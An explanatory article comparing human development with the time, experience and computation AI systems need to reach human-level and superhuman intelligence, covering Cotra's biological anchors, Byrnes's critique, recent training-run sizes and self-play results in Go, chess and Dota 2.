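# How long self-learning would take an AI system to reach human-level and superhuman intelligence, compared with human development

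## What the question asks and how learning time is measured

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-learning means that a system improves through its own trials, its own predictions or tasks it makes for itself, without people supplying the answers. The idea is nearly as old as the field. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested simulating a child's mind and educating it, rather than building an adult's mind directly. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and often ten more to become an expert. The question is how long a self-learning machine would need to reach the same level, and how much longer to pass it.

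This question has no single numerical answer because "how long" can refer to several quantities, which can differ by a factor of many thousands for the same machine. The answer also depends on how much human help still counts as self-learning and on where one sets the thresholds for "human-level" and "superhuman".

### Four measures of learning time

Someone who asks when machines will match people usually wants the waiting time, which is the number of calendar years until a system at that level exists, including the research needed to invent it. Training time covers only the days or months that one training run lasts, once engineers have a method that works. Experience time is how long one learner would take to live through the experience used in that run at human speed. Computation, which people often use as a stand-in for time, is an amount of arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point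 operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory spends eight years on designs that fail and then finds one that teaches a robot to run a household. The robot practises for three months in 5,000 simulated homes, which run side by side, each at four times real speed, on 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. The training time is three months. The experience time is 3 × 5,000 × 4 = 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. The computation comes to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole project, including the failed designs, takes a little over eight years. It would be correct to say either that the robot learned housekeeping in three months or that it needed 5,000 years of practice.

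If the laboratory doubles its chips and simulated homes, the run takes six weeks instead of three months, while experience time and computation stay the same. (This assumes the method can use twice as many homes at once without waste, which real methods can't always do.) Training time therefore depends at least as much on the laboratory's budget as on the quality of the learner. Experience time is the better guide to sample efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience.

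A person lives through one stream of experience at one speed, so twenty years of growing up is both the training time and the experience time. For software, the two can differ. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the properties responsible: operators can speed a program up, pause it, copy it together with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of many copies. Copying also means that a second household robot can start with everything the first one learned, while every human expert has to start from birth.

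Computation is also a difficult measure to use because the FLOP needed for a given skill keep falling. According to Genewein and colleagues, matching the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, takes about three times less computation each year. They multiply that by improvements in hardware (about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year) and growth in spending (about 2.5 times a year), and get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain. Converting an estimate in FLOP into a waiting time therefore requires further assumptions about money, chips and algorithms. The estimate also assumes that somebody will find a method that can use the computation.

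### Degrees of self-learning

The purest case of self-learning is trial and error from nothing. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts so that actions that lead to high scores become more likely. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system practises against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace and people don't have to provide an opponent. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way, starting with random moves, though people still supplied the rules and the definition of winning.

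In pretraining, engineers cut a huge body of mostly human-made text into short pieces, and the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually comes next, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them, but people wrote that text, so this is self-learning only in a loose sense. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks language models may learn in the wrong order. In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*, a November 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he argues that they start from the written output of human intelligence and skip the learning that comes before it in a child.

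Many recent systems add reinforcement learning after pretraining. The pretrained model repeatedly attempts tasks whose results can be checked, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs that must pass a test. An automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what led to the successful ones. The model generates the attempts itself, but its starting knowledge and usually the tasks come from people.

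At the far end, AI systems do research on their successors by writing code, running experiments or producing training data for the next model. This recursive self-improvement is "learning" only in a loose sense, because the improvement appears in the next system rather than the one that did the work. Learning time then means the length of the whole research programme rather than of one training run. Genewein and colleagues think a mild form, in which AI systems create or select training data for the next generation, is plausibly already happening.

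A fair measure of learning time depends on how much the system teaches itself. Training time covers all the experience of a system that starts from nothing, but for a pretrained system it leaves out the time people spent producing the centuries of recorded thought it starts with. Children aren't pure self-learners either, so a machine that reached adult competence from nothing, purely by trial and error, would have done something no human has done. Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist whom the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences article also covers, stresses that children choose their own problems, but they also ask questions, interpret gestures and learn from other people. They then spend a dozen years in school, where adults supply answers.

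### What counts as human-level and as superhuman

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably outperform this group and finish perhaps ten or more times faster. At the low end, 10,000 experts would do 100,000 person-years of work in ten years, and the ASI would have to do better in a year or less.

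The experts are limited to 2010 tools so that the bar, which refers to human performance, doesn't rise as better technology makes people more capable. Without that limit, the experts could even spend their decade building an ASI and then let it solve the problem.

Neither term marks a sharp line. Both are regions on a continuum that the report borrows from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined the intelligence of a learner π as

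Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable tasks μ, V is the reward that the learner can expect in a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, and the report uses it only as grounding. It does have one property that bears on learning time: it adds up reward over the learner's whole lifetime, so of two learners that end up equally skilled, the one that gets there sooner scores higher.

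Other authors set a different bar for AGI. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), puts its "Competent" level at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with "Competent", but that level compares the system only with skilled adults. Most adults can't read an X-ray or translate Portuguese at all, so the median among those who can is well above the median of everybody. Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to be able to learn new skills, which would rule out one that knows a great deal but can't learn more. They don't require the system to be in use, since legal or ethical obstacles might prevent that, so on their view the waiting time ends when the system exists.

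*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, classifies the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. A system with one serious gap fails this kind of standard, however well it performs elsewhere.

Changing these thresholds can change the answer a lot. If AGI means a median adult, the human comparison is 18 to 20 years, or a few more for a well-educated adult. The comparison starts to fail at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because a person can reach that level in one or two fields by about thirty but never in most of them. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their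 ASI. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. The step from human-level to superhuman could therefore be short if broad expert-level ability counts as superhuman, whereas their own definition of ASI requires going from the level of one person to that of an entire research field.

They consider and drop a still higher bar, "human obsolescence", which an ASI meets if it does virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of people. A forecaster could give dates decades apart for these three versions of "superhuman" without contradicting herself. A single ASI may also consist of millions of cooperating copies. If copies of an AGI cooperate well enough, someone could reach ASI by running more of them, with almost no extra learning time.

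### The human timetable

Human development is easier to measure, though it also has no single endpoint. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes checklists of what at least 75% of children can do by a given age, so the typical child reaches each milestone somewhat earlier. By 12 months, a baby calls a parent "mama" or "dada" and looks for a toy it saw someone hide, according to the CDC's *Milestone Moments*. The CDC's *Important Milestones* lists trying one or two words besides "mama" or "dada" by 15 months, and Early Stages' *Language Links* lists putting two words together, as in "more milk", by two years. Belli's *Language and Communication Milestones* reproduces the CDC's later entries of about 50 words at 30 months and a conversation with at least two back-and-forth exchanges at three years.

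*Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes a study of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, in which cognitive abilities reached adult levels at 16. Participants reached psychosocial maturity, which includes impulse control and thinking about the future, only in their twenties.

Executive function falls between the two. It covers holding information in mind, suppressing a wrong response, switching between tasks and planning. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four datasets with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 23 measures of speed and accuracy. Performance improved quickly from 10 to 15 and slightly from 15 to 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. This supports the everyday figure of about twenty years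 fairly well, although some earlier theories had put the plateau at 25 or later.

The brain keeps changing for another decade. Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain charts for the human lifespan*, pooled 123,984 scans and found that the volume of grey matter in the cortex peaks at 5.9 years, while that of white matter, the wiring between regions, peaks at 28.7. Ahmad and Yap (2026), in *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan*, review the wider evidence and describe a consistent order, with sensory and motor regions maturing early and the regions behind more complex thought much later. Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, studied how brain connections are organised in 3,802 people from birth to 90 and located the strongest turning point at around 32. That figure calls for some caution because the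 study compared different people of different ages instead of following the same people, and the turning points shift somewhat with the curve fitted to the data.

For a comparison with machines, the ages at which people perform at adult level (16 to 20) seem more useful than these anatomical dates, which don't show when intelligence develops. Cortical grey matter, for example, shrinks from the age of six onwards, while children are becoming much better at reasoning.

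Hours are a better unit than years for comparing experience. CDC's *Milestones by 15 Months* puts the sleep needs of children between one and two at 11 to 14 hours a day, which leaves 10 to 13 hours awake. Older children sleep less. If children are awake for an average of 14 hours a day, an 18-year-old has been awake for about 92,000 hours, or ten and a half continuous years. The hypothetical household robot, with 5,000 years of practice and no sleep, would have had the equivalent of about 475 such childhoods.

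Children in most rich countries spend twelve or thirteen years at school within those 92,000 waking hours. Becoming an expert then takes another ten years or 10,000 hours of practice, roughly twenty hours a week, according to a popular rule of thumb. The actual time varies by field and person. Some chess players become grandmasters in their teens, while surgeons rarely practise independently before their early thirties. Ten thousand hours is about a ninth of the waking time a school-leaver has already had. An expert's practice therefore builds on a much larger amount of ordinary experience, and an AI system would need an equivalent source of learning.

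The length of human childhood may serve a purpose rather than just reflect slow learning. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* that across a wide range of species, a longer childhood goes with greater intelligence and flexibility in the adult. She sees childhood as a protected period for trying out many possibilities before having to focus on planning toward goals. If she is right, a faster upbringing would lose some of what those twenty years provide.

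Counting human learning time from birth also leaves out the head start infants are born with. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says in the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences article that "humans are intelligent from the start", and Andreas attributes an infant's initial state to evolution. Researchers disagree about how many hours of experience, or how many FLOP, that head start is worth.

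## Estimates from the brain's computation and a human upbringing

Anyone who uses human learning to estimate machine learning has to put a value on that head start. Alan Turing put it close to nothing. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with what it would take to build an adult mind without any learning. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need about 10^9 binary digits of storage, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10^9, which leaves no days off.)

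Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed starting from a child's mind. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that this would make something like it easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He offered no evidence for this, but later estimates from human upbringing make much the same assumption.

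Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and try another. He likened this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next change deliberately. The total wait includes this search, but his comparison with a human child covers only the education that follows it.

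He also doubted that a pupil could be taught by rewards and punishments alone. The amount of information they convey cannot exceed the number given, so the teacher needs another channel, such as a language for giving orders. A machine that learned purely by trial and error could therefore need far more experience than a child does.

The parts of 1950 computers that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Turing treated the extra speed as a "margin of safety" that could cover inefficiencies elsewhere. A twenty-year childhood at a thousand times normal speed would last about a week, though Turing didn't draw that conclusion.

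### A lifetime of brain activity in FLOP

Seventy years later, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy turned the comparison with a child into an amount of computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated what it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This bar refers to effects rather than abilities, so it doesn't coincide exactly with AGI. One of her six estimates, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up:

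10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

A billion seconds is about 32 years, which she takes as the time from infancy to peak productivity. Counting only the 92,000 hours that an 18-year-old has spent awake would reduce the result to a third. This difference matters little because the other factor is much less certain.

It comes from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to make the estimate. He relies most on the one that counts the signals arriving at synapses, the connections between nerve cells. According to the figures Cotra takes from his report, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Together they receive between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals per second.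 Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second follows if a computer needs between one and about fifty operations for each signal.

He also looked at parts of the brain whose work machines can already do, such as the retina, and scaled up to the whole brain. He gives this less weight because the retina may not be typical. A third calculation gives an upper bound, based on the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy a computation physically requires. He describes the last calculation, based on how much information travels around the brain, only briefly and didn't vet it.

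Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. He also assumes that the computer has the right software and that memory and communication between chips don't limit it. A cleverer design might need far less computation, since the best way to perform a task needn't resemble the brain's way.

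If the brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, the lifetime total is 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. At 10^21 FLOP per second, the total would be 10^30 FLOP.

A computer that can run a brain-sized program can't necessarily train one. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. The lifetime anchor is meant to estimate the computation used in training by adding up all the computation a brain does during a person's upbringing.

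### The thousandfold penalty

By 2020 standards, 10^24 FLOP was a modest amount of computation, about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the computer game StarCraft II. Cotra thought machines would need more computation than a brain does, and centred her estimate on 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times as much.

Part of her reason was that existing models already used far more data than a person does. The text that the language model GPT-3 trained on would take about 100 lifetimes to read. A model that performs more computation per second usually has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and so needs even more training data. On her figures, a model that needs ten times the brain's computation to run needs about a hundred times as much to train.

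Cotra also drew on an informal comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, in which human artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. Finally, infants may be born with an intuitive grasp of faces, physics or the structure of language that a machine would have to learn. Cotra acknowledges that she chose a factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily", and she put a spread of about five powers of ten around it.

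Summaries of her report sometimes give the median of the lifetime anchor as 10^27 FLOP and sometimes as 10^28, because the report contains both figures. She got 10^27 by multiplying the brain estimate by the penalty. She then argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. So she ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with the largest reductions at the bottom. This removed about 30% of the distribution, all of it from the lower half. The new median was therefore the old 65th percentile, about 10^28 FLOP.

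Even after this correction, she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. It would require either a model much smaller than the brain that learns from very quick feedback, or a large model that learns from far less data than neural networks usually need. She considered both unlikely.

### Counting evolution as training

The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation that produced what an infant inherits, or at least assumes that the penalty covers it. The evolution anchor includes it by adding up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, which Cotra dates to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She takes the average ancestor to be a creature like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumes that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second, which equals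 the computation of a whole human upbringing every tenth of a second. The total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41 FLOP.

The firing of nerve cells in worms seems a poor measure of how difficult intelligence is to find, because evolution tested genomes, and most of this computation went into worms moving about and feeding. Cotra herself notes that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, which may be far more than an efficient search needs, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. She left the figure at 10^41 FLOP partly because she may have missed other computation, such as simulating the DNA of early ancestors. She gave this estimate a weight of 10% and kept another 10% for the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little.

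The remaining 75% went to four estimates that fall between the two. Three assume a neural network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as the brain, and extrapolate how much data it would need from the networks of 2020. They differ in how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length and thinks it could be anything from a second to several years. The fourth, the genome anchor, assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

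### The estimates as running times

To estimate how long runs of these sizes would last, suppose a laboratory has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The cluster then performs 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Suppose also that the chips never fail, that the work divides perfectly among them and, most importantly, that a working training method exists.

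| Estimate | FLOP | Weight | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, no penalty | 10^24 | – | 3.5 hours |
| Lifetime, thousandfold penalty | 10^27 | – | 145 days |
| Lifetime, after ruling out cheap runs | 10^28 | 5% | 4 years |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 4,000 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 1.2 million years |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 12 million years |
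| Neural network, horizon of hours to decades | 10^38 | 15% | 40 billion years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 4 × 10^13 years |

The last figure is about 3,000 times the age of the universe. No laboratory would start even the 4,000-year run until better chips, better algorithms and more money had shortened it to months. For most of the table, then, a higher estimate means a longer wait before training starts, with about the same training time. Cotra used the estimates this way, projecting how quickly chips and algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median date for affordable transformative AI was about 2050, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's use of computation.

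The first row is also very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computation. The run would last about two minutes at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about two weeks at the top. If a brain performs 10^21 FLOP per second, the run would last 400 years.

Another difficulty with the 3.5-hour estimate is how to divide the work among the chips. Simulating one brain at normal speed would take two and a half of these chips, so the cluster of 200,000 could run either 80,000 brains at normal speed or one brain 80,000 times faster. If it ran 80,000 brains, each would have only 3.5 hours of experience by the end, and nobody knows in general how to combine those experiences into one upbringing. If it ran one brain, all 200,000 chips would have to exchange signals fast enough to work as a single brain at that speed.

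### Byrnes's case for a missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, asks what would make the anchor that Cotra trusted least right. He assumes that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people are capable of understanding this algorithm and will eventually work it out, though nobody has yet. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions.

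If so, the argument that companies would already have trained a transformative model is no longer convincing, because they had enough computation but couldn't run an algorithm that nobody had discovered. GPT-3's enormous data needs are also irrelevant, because a machine that learns the way a brain does should need about as much experience as a brain.

Byrnes also thinks that the thousandfold penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 is already an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain on a computer. On typical hardware, that simulation might draw about 200 kilowatts, while a real brain uses about 20 watts, so the figure includes a ten-thousandfold disadvantage in energy. Multiplying by another thousand because things people build are generally less efficient than natural ones would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense as an estimate for the same simulation.

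He expects the correct factor to be well below one, because once engineers understand what a group of neurons computes, they can program that computation directly. He gives the example of a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a repeating wave of activity. Instead of simulating the whole circuit, a computer could calculate a sine function with one line of code.

The double-counting objection works well against the comparison with manufactured goods, but it doesn't remove the other reasons for a penalty. GPT-3 needed far more text than any person reads, and Byrnes can set this aside only by assuming a different kind of learner. He also leaves mostly unanswered what infants inherit, since answering it would require a long detour into neuroscience. He and Cotra therefore disagree mainly about whether the first transformative system will learn like a brain or like the neural networks of 2020.

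Byrnes estimates the training time from AlphaStar, which used 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. Thirty years of experience would need ten times as much computation, which takes 140 days at the same rate. A machine could therefore go through about 80 seconds of experience per second. Byrnes adds that thirty years may be more than necessary, because the most capable 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

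The calculation assumes that a brain-like algorithm would divide among chips as easily as AlphaStar did. Byrnes thinks communication between chips would no longer limit the speed, because most connections in the brain are short and would stay within a single chip. By his rough count, this reduces the traffic between chips about a thousandfold, though he warns that he is no expert on parallel computing. He also cites a comparison by the research group AI Impacts, which implies that supercomputers in 2015 couldn't quite pass signals fast enough to run a brain at normal speed. If that limit still applied, one upbringing would take decades.

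The 140 days are also only a small part of the time between discovering the algorithm and reaching transformative AI. Engineers would have to turn the first crude version into something that runs well on large clusters. The comparable step for neural networks took about seven years, from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses three to six years for a brain-like method because much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. Allowing for a few full-length runs, he finds it plausible (a chance above 25%) that transformative AI would follow within ten years of the discovery. He doesn't estimate when the discovery might happen.

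### Training runs that have passed the lifetime anchor

When Cotra wrote, no company had trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, but several have since used far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the central estimate of the brain's computation, training GPT-4 took about as much computation as 20 human upbringings, and training Grok 4 took about as much as 500.

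Most of these figures are estimates by people outside the companies. *Compute-intensive models*, a public database, bases its figure of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 on how long 100,000 chips ran, and Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative". But an error of a factor of two or three wouldn't change the comparison with 10^24 FLOP. For Grok 4 to have used less computation than a brain does in a lifetime, the brain would have to perform more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, five times the top of Carlsmith's range.

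None of this had produced AGI by February 2026, when *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast, still described AGI as not yet invented. So the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which a lifetime of brain computation is enough for any available learning method, is wrong, though Cotra never believed that version. If anything, the result supports her view that neural networks have a computation penalty relative to the brain, because Grok 4 used 500 lifetimes' worth of computation and didn't reach AGI. With the methods of 2025, the penalty must be more than 500, unless the brain estimate is much too low.

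Cotra's adjusted medians of 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP are harder to judge. Grok 4 used less raw computation than either, but the medians assume 2020 algorithms, and a model trained in 2025 needs less computation for the same result. Alexander cites estimates that the computation needed for a given result has fallen about threefold a year. Over five years that is a factor of about 240, which would make Grok 4 equivalent to a 2020 run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, well above both medians. If efficiency had instead improved by the 30% a year that Cotra expected, Grok 4 would be equivalent to only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is between them. The measured rate also varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The adjusted anchor looks worse than it did in 2020, but Cotra's broad distribution around it allows for higher values.

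These runs don't count against Byrnes's scenario, since they all trained deep neural networks and his premise is that AGI requires something else. They aren't good evidence for it either, because a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would also fall short if neural networks just need 10^31. His scenario also assumes that nobody has already built AGI by another route, so it will never be tested if somebody does so first with ordinary neural networks.

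### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

Cotra's projection of the waiting time has held up less well than her general approach. Alexander credits her with recognizing that progress would come largely from more computation, and with forecasting spending and chip prices almost correctly. Her large error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one image-recognition study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

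Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made her model underestimate the growth of effective compute. The model implied that it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. According to the figures Alexander cites, it grew by a factor of 10.7, close to the 11.25 that Genewein and colleagues calculate. Over six years, the gap compounds to a factor of nearly 700. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the projected date for AGI moved to 2030.

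The biological estimates had surprisingly little to do with this. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. He thinks this may be the method working as intended, or it may be luck. Luck seems at least as good an explanation, because an estimate based on worms doesn't become informative when another estimate is too low by a similar amount. And if changing the growth rates can move the date by about twenty years while removing most of the anchors hardly moves it, we aren't learning much from the brain about when AGI will arrive.

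Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected from the start that the anchors were unreliable and that researchers would probably find a new method before the old one succeeded in the 2050s. Alexander replies that no such method had appeared by early 2026, although he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. The closest candidate came in 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering. Alexander treats this as a change in the existing trend rather than a new paradigm. But it weakens the comparison with a human upbringing, because Cotra's totals cover only training, and a model's ability now depends partly on how much computation it uses on each problem afterwards.

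Training runs may soon use as much computation as the adjusted anchor, whatever one assumes about algorithms. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach 10^28 FLOP around the middle of 2027. A year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest run on record, so either growth has slowed or companies disclose less. Epoch AI also calculates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centre campuses companies were already discussing for 2030 could supply enough power for runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If neural networks trained on that scale, with ten more years of algorithmic improvements, still fall short of AGI, then the lifetime anchor is too low for that kind of learner, even with a thousandfold penalty.

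## Experiments in games: how long self-play took to pass human players

Researchers have measured several times how long self-learning takes to pass human level in games. The best-known runs took between nine hours and ten months. The programs got far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime, and some also had a lot of human help.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe how it learned. The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for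 a loss to +1 for a win. Training then repeats five steps:

1. **Play.** The program plays both sides of a game. At the start, the network's parameters are random.
2. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each line favours moves that have scored well so far, or that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result enters the average score of every move on the way there. The more often the search has visited a move, the more likely the program is to play it. These probabilities are called π.
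3. **Record.** The rules decide the winner, z = +1 or −1. The program stores every position together with its π and z.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.
5. **Repeat.** The new network plays the best earlier one and replaces it if it wins 55% of the games. The winner generates the next batch of games.

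This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself. The network therefore learns from somewhat stronger play than its own, and as it improves, so does the search that uses it. The real results of the games keep the network and the search from reinforcing each other's errors.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and influence, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. Ladders, a type of capturing sequence, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

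Silver and his colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training.

A second run used a larger network, lasted 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. A 200-point gap corresponds to winning 75% of games, so a gap of 1,446 points implies odds of about 4,000 to 1, though this is an extrapolation from games between programs. In Go, then, it took weeks at most to get from the level of the best humans to far beyond it.

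Training time alone doesn't account for this strength, because some of it came from searching through possible moves during the game. Without any search, the trained network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

### Nine hours on 5,000 chips

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that training took nine hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours, the shogi program Elmo after two hours, and the AlphaGo version that beat Lee after 30 hours. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 155 games and lost six.

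Other figures for Go also circulate because the preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reported a different run. That run took 34 hours and passed the same AlphaGo version after eight hours. It used 64 chips to train the network, while the later 13-day run used 16. The preprint's count of 21 million Go games therefore doesn't apply to the later run.

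AlphaZero learned chess in four hours of training, but 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), were generating games throughout. Over the full nine-hour run, they played 44 million games, according to the preprint. A single TPU would have needed about five years to play that many. A person playing day and night, at an hour per game, would need 5,000 years.

AlphaZero must have passed the best human chess players in less than four hours, the time it took to pass Stockfish. Stockfish was already much stronger than any human, and computers had been ahead of people at chess since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

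The research leading up to the nine-hour run took much longer than the run itself. The preprint mentions NeuroChess, a 1995 program that used reinforcement learning to evaluate positions from 175 hand-chosen features. It won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. The nine-hour run came after another 22 years of research.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. "General" here refers to the algorithm. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go.

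### Ten months of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes, and each team sees only what is near its own units. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The program learned by playing itself, without using human games. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months. OpenAI (2019) puts its experience at about 45,000 years of play. An earlier version with about 10,000 years lost to professionals in August 2018. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to turn professional, according to a news report, *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*. By that estimate, OpenAI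 Five had 20,000 to 33,000 times as much practice as a person needs to turn professional.

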